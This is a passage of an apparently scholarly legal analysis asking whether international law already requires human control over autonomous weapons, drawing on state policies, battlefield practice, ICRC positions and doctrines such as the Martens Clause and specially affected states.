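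The CCW's members discussed this question in November 2026. An early compromise, as Løvold recounts it, would have had the new protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". This language is weak evidence for a customary rule of human control, because it emerged while the United States and Russia were whittling the proposal down. A government that wants no new obligations has reason to say that a treaty would merely codify existing law, by which it means the general rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm, not a duty of human control. By the final text, states had not agreed to describe the protocol as either codifying existing law or developing new rules.

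The argument from treaty calls is therefore weak by itself, but an omission in the resolutions makes it more persuasive. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed that genocide was already a crime, then asked for a convention. Governments could have affirmed in a single sentence that human control was already required by law in any of the resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025, but they did not.

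## Do states act as if human control were required?

Governments have never declared that the law already requires human control over the use of force, and the UN resolutions are vague. Lawyers could still argue for a customary rule if armed forces consistently kept people in control of attacks and their governments said the law required it. The first evidence to examine is the rules that defence ministries write for their own forces.

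### The rules governments set for themselves

The United States has published the most detailed rules. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

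The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a soldier to approve each target. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. They check, for example, that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or seek an operator's input. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles do not need this review, and the deputy defence secretary may waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the policy in 2023, said that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

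The department does not present human judgement as a legal duty. People who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war and applicable treaties, but the sentence on human judgement cites no law. It reads as a design standard that the department chose for itself. The heading "Policy" is weak evidence for this reading, because the next paragraph, on obeying the law of war, comes under the same heading.

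On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could, among other risks, curtail commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. His worry makes sense only if that ability depends largely on the directive. A customary duty would bind the United States however the directive was rewritten.

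Britain comes closest to describing human involvement as a legal requirement. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and said that using them without such involvement could not satisfy the basic principles of humanitarian law. But it accepted that people could exercise control by setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, which is much less than approving each attack.

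France gives both legal and ethical reasons for its policy on autonomous weapons. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France refused to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because it doubted that they could comply with humanitarian law. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. France gives up little by renouncing weapons beyond all human control, since few commanders would want them.

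China has set out its position mainly in papers for the Geneva talks. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that only a weapon that could not be switched off would qualify. In its 2022 paper, it said that acceptable autonomous weapons always remain under human control and can be suspended by people at any time. China has not published anything comparable to the American directive, so outsiders know much more about its diplomacy than about its orders to its forces.

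Russia agrees that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but insists that each state may choose how. In its Geneva papers, it has argued that control need not be direct, that existing law is sufficient, and that the phrase "meaningful human control" politicises the discussion. Russia therefore accepts the principle in a form that would hardly restrict its own conduct.

### Weapons that already choose their targets

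Navies have used weapons that can fire by themselves for decades. In the 1960s designers worried that sailors could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so they automated more and more of the work. Bode (2025) recounts in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that the American Phalanx gun, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale missile system can all track and target automatically. A Crotale operator has only a limited time to override the system's choice. Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems.

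This practice is old, widespread and public, and it is strong evidence against any customary rule that a person must approve every attack. It could still fit a weaker rule, under which people decide when and where the weapon operates and can stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper, reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. But this restraint doesn't show that states felt legally bound, because a navy has its own reasons to supervise a gun that might shoot down its helicopters. In the *Lotus* case, the rarity of prosecutions likewise didn't show that states felt legally bound to refrain from them.

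Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target, use the same technology farther from their operators. Bode counts at least fifteen armed forces that have them. The anti-personnel models that she and Tom Watts examined can fly for fifteen minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so a target may come into view long after launch. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, can strike without human intervention. Most manufacturers say that an operator supervises or approves attacks, but many also hint that their products could attack without one.

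These specifications describe what the weapons can do but not how soldiers have used them. In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision in 2020. The panel did not show how it knew that the drone was in its autonomous mode, and the manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out its missions from start to finish. Before the report, however, STM had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. The drone could therefore probably have attacked by itself, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

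Drones in Ukraine use autonomy largely to cope with jamming, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot usually crashes or drifts off course. With automated final guidance, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone through the last stretch if the signal fails. Under the American definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the particular target. It would be autonomous if the pilot told it to find and attack any tank of a certain model. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons likewise excludes those that only lock on to a target chosen beforehand. Even widespread use of these drones is therefore little evidence of whether states follow a rule about who chooses the target.

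The evidence for more autonomous drones is less consistent. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and says that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself. However, Ukraine is a party to the war, and a computer found in a wreck can show what the drone was built to do but not whether a person or the drone chose its last target.

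The best-reported case of AI-assisted targeting in the Middle East involves decision-support systems, which propose targets but leave the strike to people. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. The evidence for how quickly officers worked is anonymous testimony from several people.

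American officials have been more open. In February 2024 they told Bloomberg that Project Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made the Maven Smart System a formal, long-term programme, according to CSIS. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

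By both countries' accounts, a person still makes the final decision, so decision-support systems do not count as autonomous weapons under most definitions. CSIS argues that the definition should change to include software that can itself select targets and direct weapons at them. A state could comply with a customary rule that covered only the drone or missile even if its personnel approved a machine's proposals almost automatically.

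### Can practice set the standard by itself?

Bode and her colleague Hendrik Huelss developed an influential account of how this might happen, most fully in their 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. They think a standard can develop without discussion, although international lawyers and diplomats usually imagine that states discuss a standard, agree on it and then follow it. Engineers design a weapon, officers write procedures for it, and crews learn what the machine does and what is left to them. As other countries adopt similar systems, this division of work begins to look normal. By the time diplomats discuss how much human control is appropriate, armed forces have already answered the question in practice, and the diplomats are under pressure to accept that answer.

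Bode's evidence is mainly about the quality of human control in systems that still have an operator. Air-defence operators now mostly watch the system until they suddenly have to make a decision within seconds. The system may be too complex for them to understand why it has identified something as hostile. Loitering munitions add uncertainty about where and when force will be used. People using decision-support systems may trust the system's proposals more than their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. Bode concludes that states have unintentionally come to treat a reduced form of human control as appropriate, and she wants governments to choose the standard deliberately.

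She and Watts based the air-defence part of this argument on five disasters: the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser killed 290 people on an Iranian airliner after misreading data that the ship's computers had recorded correctly. In 2003 a Patriot missile system classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile, and its American crew fired, killing both airmen.

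These cases show that a person at the controls may have little real control, but they are weaker evidence that states accept this. A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 recommended more operator involvement and control, which suggests that it saw the operators' limited control as a fault. The governments that complained about the airliners argued mainly that destroying civilian aircraft was unlawful, not that states had a duty to keep people in control of weapons.

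A social norm is not yet law, a distinction Bode herself draws when she describes social norms as often implicit, unwritten and not publicly discussed. Lawyers look for opinio juris, or acceptance as law, in what governments say publicly about their legal duties. Inferring it from how armies design their weapons would mean deriving opinio juris from state practice, the other element of custom, which the International Law Commission does not allow. The commitment to human control is also less explicit than Bode suggests. She calls an explicit commitment a "soft legal norm", citing the CCW's guiding principles among other texts, but those principles refer to "human-machine interaction", and the American declaration she cites refers to senior officials overseeing military AI.

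Her argument matters most for what a customary rule could contain. State practice and the belief that the law requires it must concern the same rule. If governments declared that the law requires human control, a court would still examine what armies had been doing, and would find that operators had only a few seconds to override a machine. It might then recognise a duty to keep a person somewhere in the process, but nothing stricter. Supporters of a strong standard would need both better declarations and changes in how armies operate.

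### Denial and open defence

Governments' responses to accusations can show whether they feel bound, since, on the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, denials and excuses can confirm a rule. Governments tend to deny that a machine acted alone. Israel insisted that its analysts make the decisions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when its forces use autonomous capabilities. That goes further than the directive, which allows weapons to select and attack targets without further human input. STM's denial about the Kargu-2 counts for less, because a manufacturer cannot speak for a state.

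In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump also accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A government that considered oversight unimportant would not make this complaint, but he did not say that the competitors were breaking international law.

These denials are weaker evidence than the ones about poison gas. Iraq reaffirmed the ban on gas while denying a violation, whereas Israel and the United States have only described their own procedures. Both have reason to do so even if no rule exists, because voters and allies dislike the idea of machines deciding whom to kill.

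Governments openly defend autonomy in weapons. They buy and display automatic air-defence weapons, and Russia argues in Geneva for its freedom to decide what control means. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new US Autonomous Warfare Command in a public speech. Its planners aim for it to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A government that thought autonomy legally suspect would probably have chosen another name, though the name doesn't prove that the Pentagon plans to remove people from decisions. The command will cover drones and other unmanned systems in general, many of which people steer remotely.

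The decisive evidence would be whether a state that had attacked people selected by a machine alone denied doing so or openly defended it as legal. No government appears to have publicly admitted such an attack, so the absence of a legal defence is hard to interpret. States may be following a rule, hiding breaches of it, or waiting for weapons that are good enough.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can seldom tell these explanations apart because autonomy depends mostly on software and orders. Poisoned soldiers have symptoms and mines can be photographed, but a drone that chose its own target looks the same from the ground as one whose pilot chose the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that some American weapons can already work fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in use only because of doctrine and policy. A commander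 could change that practice without changing anything visible.

Armed forces also say little about particular weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any specific system in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" almost three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Trump's June memorandum also provided for a classified annex, and the directive's waiver clause does not require the Pentagon to announce when it waives a review. Even so, the Pentagon publishes more than China or Russia does.

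A government that obeys every rule still has good reason for this silence, because an enemy that knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its tanks. Manufacturers have the opposite incentive and may exaggerate what their products can do, as STM perhaps did with the Kargu-2.

Secrecy also distorts the legal enquiry, because hidden conduct does not count towards custom. The remaining evidence is mostly published policy and official statements, which may be more favourable to human control than the conduct is. A lawyer who relied on this evidence could find a rule that armies were secretly ignoring. Nor could the lawyer prove that states may act without human control, because uses that nobody knows about cannot establish a permission.

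### What a contract shows about a legal view

A contract dispute in early 2026 revealed part of the American position. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what *Arms Control Today* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk.

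Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into wider policy. Through contracts or other means, national security agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially alter an AI system on which American forces depend. As far as the law permits, and subject to temporary waivers, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

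The Pentagon apparently does not believe the law prohibits all fully autonomous weapons. If it did, promising not to use Claude in them would not have ruled out any use it considered lawful. The directive supports this reading, since it provides a way to approve such weapons.

But the government had another reason to refuse. It did not want a supplier to decide what its forces may do. It could object on that ground even to a clause that repeated a ban it fully accepted, because the supplier might then claim a say in whether soldiers had broken the ban. The Pentagon also wanted the surveillance safeguard removed, yet in June the president prohibited the use of AI for unlawful surveillance. The government's refusal of a contractual limit is therefore weak evidence that it considers everything beyond the limit lawful.

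The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't show whether states treat human control as required. If custom already required it, the phrase would exclude weapons without human control. Anthropic's refusal isn't evidence of such a rule either, since a company's conduct is not state practice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is an objection about engineering rather than international law.

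Legislation would be clearer evidence. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over the lethal use of force. If it became law, the provision would count as American practice, but it would show opinio juris only if Congress or the government said that international law required it, and not just that it was sensible military policy.

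## Does existing law already require human control?

Any state that uses an autonomous weapon in an armed conflict must already follow the general rules on choosing targets and sparing civilians. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which about 175 states have joined. Governments accept the main rules as customary law, so those rules also bind states that have not joined, such as the United States, Israel and India. If an army cannot obey these rules without a human decision, the law already requires human control, whether or not a decade of declarations has created a new duty.

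Lawyers have disputed this since 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its first report against "killer robots". Schmitt (2013) responded with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*. The dispute is mainly about three rules: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

### Distinction

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always meets both conditions, but a hotel meets them only in unusual circumstances, such as when troops are sleeping there.

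A person's status can change even faster. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to make money remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk, while Belgium and France treat it as a surrender.

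Suppose an army learns that enemy soldiers are riding to the front in ordinary utility trucks, and launches a weapon programmed to hit trucks of that shape. An hour later, families are fleeing along the same road in similar trucks. A pilot could look before firing, but in this attack the only human decision was to launch the weapon an hour earlier, and the weapon cannot tell who is in the trucks.

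### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have done. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can program such a judgement in advance, because it depends on ethics as well as law and the possible situations are endless.

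One version of Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that destroys air-defence radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, as Jensen (2020) notes in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. In that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar from an empty field into the courtyard of an apartment block. The munition picks up the same signal in both places, but the expected civilian harm has risen from nothing to dozens of deaths. The military advantage of destroying the radar also falls sharply once the attacker's aircraft are safely home.

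The ICRC accepts that an attacker assessing the military advantage of destroying a radar may count how this helps destroy the whole air-defence system, provided the overall attack has defined limits. That makes the advantage easier to estimate before launch, but it doesn't make it easier to estimate how many civilians will be near the radar.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

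On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircrew used a camera to guide a bomb towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge moments before impact, too late for the crew to steer the bomb away. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal could not agree on whether the crew had been reckless, but recommended against an investigation.

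The disagreement was possible only because someone could have stopped the attack after the first bomb. That is the main reason for reading a human role into Article 57. But the case doesn't show that a human role protects civilians. A machine with good software might have detected the train and withheld the second bomb, though one with poor software would have detected only a bridge.

### What the Red Cross thinks the law requires

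In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that existing law requires people to decide whether an attack is lawful. It says they can leave technical tasks to a machine, but they must judge whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to be legal, and they remain accountable for that judgement.

Much then depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike on a target the weapon selects as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It acknowledges that others disagree, but notes that the CCW's rules on mines also apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Because no person assesses the strikes after activation, the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander can do this only if the weapon operates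 within narrow limits.

The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature, whatever the limits on its use, if users cannot understand or predict what it will do, and compares using one to firing blind. It thinks this probably applies to systems that keep learning after launch and to some swarms. It also thinks the rule on precautions may require an army to choose a different weapon if that weapon would let a person step in and so reduce civilian harm.

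This standard is demanding, but it does not require a person to approve each target. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles on the open sea while a sailor supervises would probably meet it.

The ICRC also wants a treaty that goes further. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians. There would be limits on time, area and number of strikes, and a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off wherever feasible.

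The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that existing law already bans all such weapons. It thinks a rigorous legal review of new weapons should already impose many of the limits it wants, but concedes that states differ over which limits follow from existing law. The ICRC is therefore claiming that the law requires human judgement about every attack, and asking states to settle what that means in practice.

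### If the machine gets it right

Some states and experts think international humanitarian law regulates only effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others think it also requires humans to make the evaluations it calls for. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined both views in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* and concluded that the law gives no general answer about the type or degree of human involvement.

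Jensen, an American law professor, defends the first view. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying that a human must do it. In a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, he proposes a standard of the "best application possible" instead of the best "humanly possible". Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that enhancing human control as such is not a purpose of the law-of-war treaties, and that control can be a useful means but should not be an end in itself.

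Supporters of autonomous weapons say they could cause less civilian harm than weapons operated by people, an argument Shany (2025) summarises in *Programmed to Obey*. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) criticises the assumption that only humans can comply with the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armies are developing and deploying them. People do make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, American forces watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, mistook the driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

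The wording of Article 57 partly supports both sides. It places the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people. During negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland and several other states objected that this phrase might put too heavy a burden on junior officers. They were arguing about rank, and nobody imagined that the decision-maker might not be a person. But Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack. The attack must stop if the problem "becomes apparent", and a weapon that detected a train and turned away would arguably satisfy that.

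Both views assume that a person decides to launch the weapon. They differ on how far that person may rely on what the machine will do later. If the truck-hunting weapon had proved better than pilots at telling soldiers from families, then on the effects view a commander who knew this and launched it would have exercised judgement. On the ICRC's view, the commander still wouldn't know who would be in the trucks, and a good average would not make each strike lawful. The ICRC's demand seems stricter than what the law requires of an artillery officer, who must judge reasonably on the available information but cannot be certain who will be where the shells land.

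*So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a Norwegian article from 2018, takes a position in between. It says that the law binds the person using the machine, not the machine itself, but that the degree of control in time and space is "not a set menu". Most governments seem to hold a similar view. Germany and Greece have said that the law requires a degree of human control. Britain told the CCW in 2019 that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. Even Russia, which insists that states choose the forms of control, said in September 2026, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control is important for obeying the law.

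The existing rules therefore support a duty for a person to make a genuine legal judgement before launching the weapon, and to know enough about the weapon and where it will be used to make that judgement. They do not clearly support a duty to approve each target.

### The Martens Clause

Some lawyers look for a stronger duty in the Martens Clause, a fallback for cases that treaties do not cover. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at The Hague in 1899 to end a deadlock over how much authority an occupying army has over the local population. In Additional Protocol I, it protects civilians and combatants through principles that come from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

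In its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch concluded that weapons without meaningful human control would violate the Martens Clause in two ways. They would offend against humanity because a machine cannot feel compassion or understand the value of the life it takes, and against public conscience because so many people and governments object to them. In a 2013 survey, 55 percent of Americans opposed the trend towards such weapons, as did 73 percent of those on active military duty. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 percent were opposed. By 2018, 26 states wanted a ban, and the African Group at the CCW had called it inhumane and against public conscience to let machines decide who lives or dies.

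These figures are weak evidence of what the law is. A majority of 56 percent does not show that the public conscience is settled, and Human Rights Watch itself notes that how a question is asked can influence the answers. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, reported in 2016 that Americans became noticeably more willing to accept such weapons when told they would protect soldiers better than the alternatives.

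The larger objection is that the Martens Clause may not itself prohibit any weapon. The United States told the CCW in 2015 that it "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that humanity and conscience were a relevant framework for moral questions. On the narrowest reading, the clause is merely a reminder that custom still applies where treaties are silent. Human Rights Watch replies that this would make the words about humanity and conscience redundant. Others treat those words as independent sources of law, which would make a weapon illegal simply because it offends public conscience. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought the words should guide judges when the meaning of a rule is in doubt.

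Courts have mostly agreed with Cassese, who wrote some of the case law himself. In January 2000 he presided over the *Kupreškić* trial at the Yugoslavia tribunal, which concerned a massacre of Bosnian Muslims. The judges held that the clause had not made humanity and conscience independent sources of law, but that courts should use both where a rule is imprecise. In its 1996 nuclear opinion, the ICJ had called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but it found no specific ban on nuclear weapons despite decades of public protest against them.

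In *Kupreškić*, the judges also said that because of the Martens clause, opinio juris may matter much more than practice in humanitarian law, and on this basis they treated reprisals against civilians in combat areas as contrary to custom. If they were right, declarations on human control would need far less support from military practice. But few have followed them. Britain had reserved a limited right to such reprisals when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, and the Red Cross study of 2005 found it difficult to conclude that a customary ban had formed. The International Law Commission's two-element test makes no exception for humanitarian law.

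The clause can therefore help a judge who is unsure whether "those who plan or decide" must exercise real judgement, but it does not by itself make a weapon illegal. The ICRC left it out of the 2025 paper.

### From a general rule to a specific duty

The ban on attacking civilians covers every weapon, so a drone may not bomb a crowded market even without a separate custom about drones. Because the state practice and legal belief behind the ban also count for new weapons, arguing from existing law requires much less new evidence than arguing for a new rule.

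Judges sometimes derive a duty that states had not spelled out. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Although the treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, the ICJ held in 1949 that Albania had a duty to warn approaching ships. It relied on "elementary considerations of humanity", freedom of navigation, and the duty of states not to let others misuse their territory. It did not survey how states had warned of mines in peacetime.

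The method is open to abuse because a general rule is usually compatible with several specific ones. The principle of distinction, for example, could imply that a person must approve every target, that a person must set limits on time and area, or only that the weapon must be reliable. A judge who chooses among these without looking at practice is close to legislating. In a 1984 case on the sea boundary between Canada and the United States, a chamber of the ICJ said that customary rules must be tested against practice, "not by deduction from preconceived ideas".

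Landmines help test how much the rule of distinction requires. The ICRC classes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a mine explodes when something sets it off and no person chooses the victim. Distinction has always applied to mines, yet the Red Cross study found only a customary duty to take particular care with them, and states that wanted a ban had to write a treaty. If distinction does not outlaw a weapon that a child can trigger, it is hard to see how it alone could outlaw a drone that recognises tanks. The CCW's amended mines protocol requires its parties to fence or monitor certain minefields and to limit how long some mines stay active. This supports a duty to set limits in advance, which is the more modest reading of human control.

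A derived duty also lasts only as long as the reasoning behind it. If the law requires human control because machines cannot apply distinction or proportionality well enough, the duty shrinks as machines improve, unless the law values human decisions for their own sake. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required by International Law?*, a 2018 post for the European Society of International Law, argues that it does. Under its reading, people must make legal judgements in real time. It also cites the African Group's view that human control is a legal standard, not a matter of goodwill. Taken literally, a real-time requirement would make the automatic modes of naval guns illegal, though dozens of states have used such weapons for decades.

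### What later statements can do to a treaty

States can also change how a treaty is read without creating custom. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. The parties are interpreting existing law, so nobody has to show a general practice or opinio juris. The ICJ relied on this rule in 2025 when it took the 1.5°C goal from decisions of the climate conferences.

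In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on how the parties' later agreements and practice affect the interpretation of a treaty. Such an agreement need not be binding, and silence can count as acceptance if the situation called for a response. A decision adopted by consensus at a conference of the parties can qualify if it shows that they agree on the substance. The Commission presumes that parties who apply a treaty in a certain way mean to interpret it, not to amend it.

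The method does require agreement among the parties, not just a majority. When Australia challenged Japan's whaling in the Antarctic, it relied on International Whaling Commission resolutions that urged states to do research without killing whales. In 2014 the ICJ held that many of these resolutions had passed without Japan's support and so did not establish an agreed interpretation, though Japan lost the case on other grounds. By the same reasoning, the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons would not establish an agreed reading of Additional Protocol I, because Russia, a party, has voted against all of them.

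The CCW's consensus texts are better candidates. In 2019 the expert group agreed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. According to its chair, the elements the group adopted in September 2026 require control and human judgement for the same purpose. A court could cite both to show that states read the existing rules as requiring human judgement.

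But the group adopted those elements without prejudice to later discussions, and dozens of the Protocol's parties do not belong to the CCW. The group also did not agree on how much control is enough. Austria warned at the same September meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. An agreed reading could settle that the duties in Article 57 fall on people, but it would leave open how many hours a radar-hunting munition may fly.

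The United States never ratified the Protocol, so an agreed interpretation of it would not bind American forces as treaty law. The interpretation would bind them only if it had also become part of the corresponding customary rule, and proving that would again require evidence of state practice and opinio juris.

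## Can objecting military powers block a rule or exempt themselves?

If enough of the states that matter most object while a customary rule is forming, the rule may never form. If it forms anyway, a state that objected throughout may be exempt, while other states are bound. Few states have objected to the texts on autonomous weapons, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel. India and China have also withheld support at times.

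### States that a rule affects most

Five or six votes against a text that more than 160 states support would normally count for little, but they count for more if the voters are specially affected states, whose participation the ICJ called indispensable in the *North Sea* cases of 1969. The idea made obvious sense for the seabed, since 26 of the 130 or so states at the time had no coast. Switzerland, for example, had joined the 1958 convention on the continental shelf but had no seabed boundary to draw. But the Court did not define the term, and according to Heller's *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018), neither the Court nor legal scholars have worked it out systematically since.

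Military powers have offered their own definition of "specially affected" states. In 1995 the United States told the ICJ that no customary rule could arise over the objection of the nuclear-weapon states, "the states whose interests are most specially affected". As Heller notes, this left open whether one such state could block a rule alone. Britain also counted the countries that host nuclear weapons, enlarging the group of objectors. In 1996 the Court found no customary ban on nuclear weapons, but it did not expressly adopt this argument. Two dissenting judges thought nuclear weapons specially affect every state. In their 2006 response to the Red Cross study, American officials extended the idea to war in general, arguing that only states with a "distinctive history" of taking part in armed conflict qualify.

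The argument over specially affected states returned when the International Law Commission was finishing its conclusions on custom. Its drafters had moved the idea from the conclusions to the commentary, but several governments wanted it to have a larger role, according to comments the Commission published in February 2018. Israel proposed that no rule could exist unless specially affected states both practised it and accepted it as law, and that their practice should carry "significantly greater weight" than that of others. The Netherlands, which now sponsors UN resolutions on military AI, agreed on both points. China wanted "fuller consideration" for specially affected states, but said that such a state could be big or small, rich or poor, so long as it had a concrete interest in the rules and actual influence over them. The Commission kept the idea in the commentary.

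The best argument for giving these states extra weight is that they know more. The American comment quotes the lawyer Theodor Meron, who thought that Switzerland could teach more about the law of neutrality than countries that had never practised it, and that the record of major military powers was similarly informative about war. The British scholar Michael Akehurst accepted that some states influence custom more than others, but only because they act more often and more publicly. If he was right, a country with no drones may add little evidence, but no principle requires a court to discount the evidence it does add.

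### States on the receiving end

Heller argues that the doctrine of specially affected states also covers states that suffer a practice, so a coherent version would work against its main users by giving countries in the Global South considerable power over custom. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, also thinks the doctrine could strengthen these countries.

In a 1974 dispute over Iceland's fishing zone, Judge Sture Petrén thought that a rule allowing such wide zones would not form because the states whose interests they threatened had protested. The 2005 Red Cross study treated countries whose people need humanitarian aid as specially affected, along with the countries that often provide it. On blinding lasers, however, it named the states developing them as specially affected, while acknowledging that others might be the victims.

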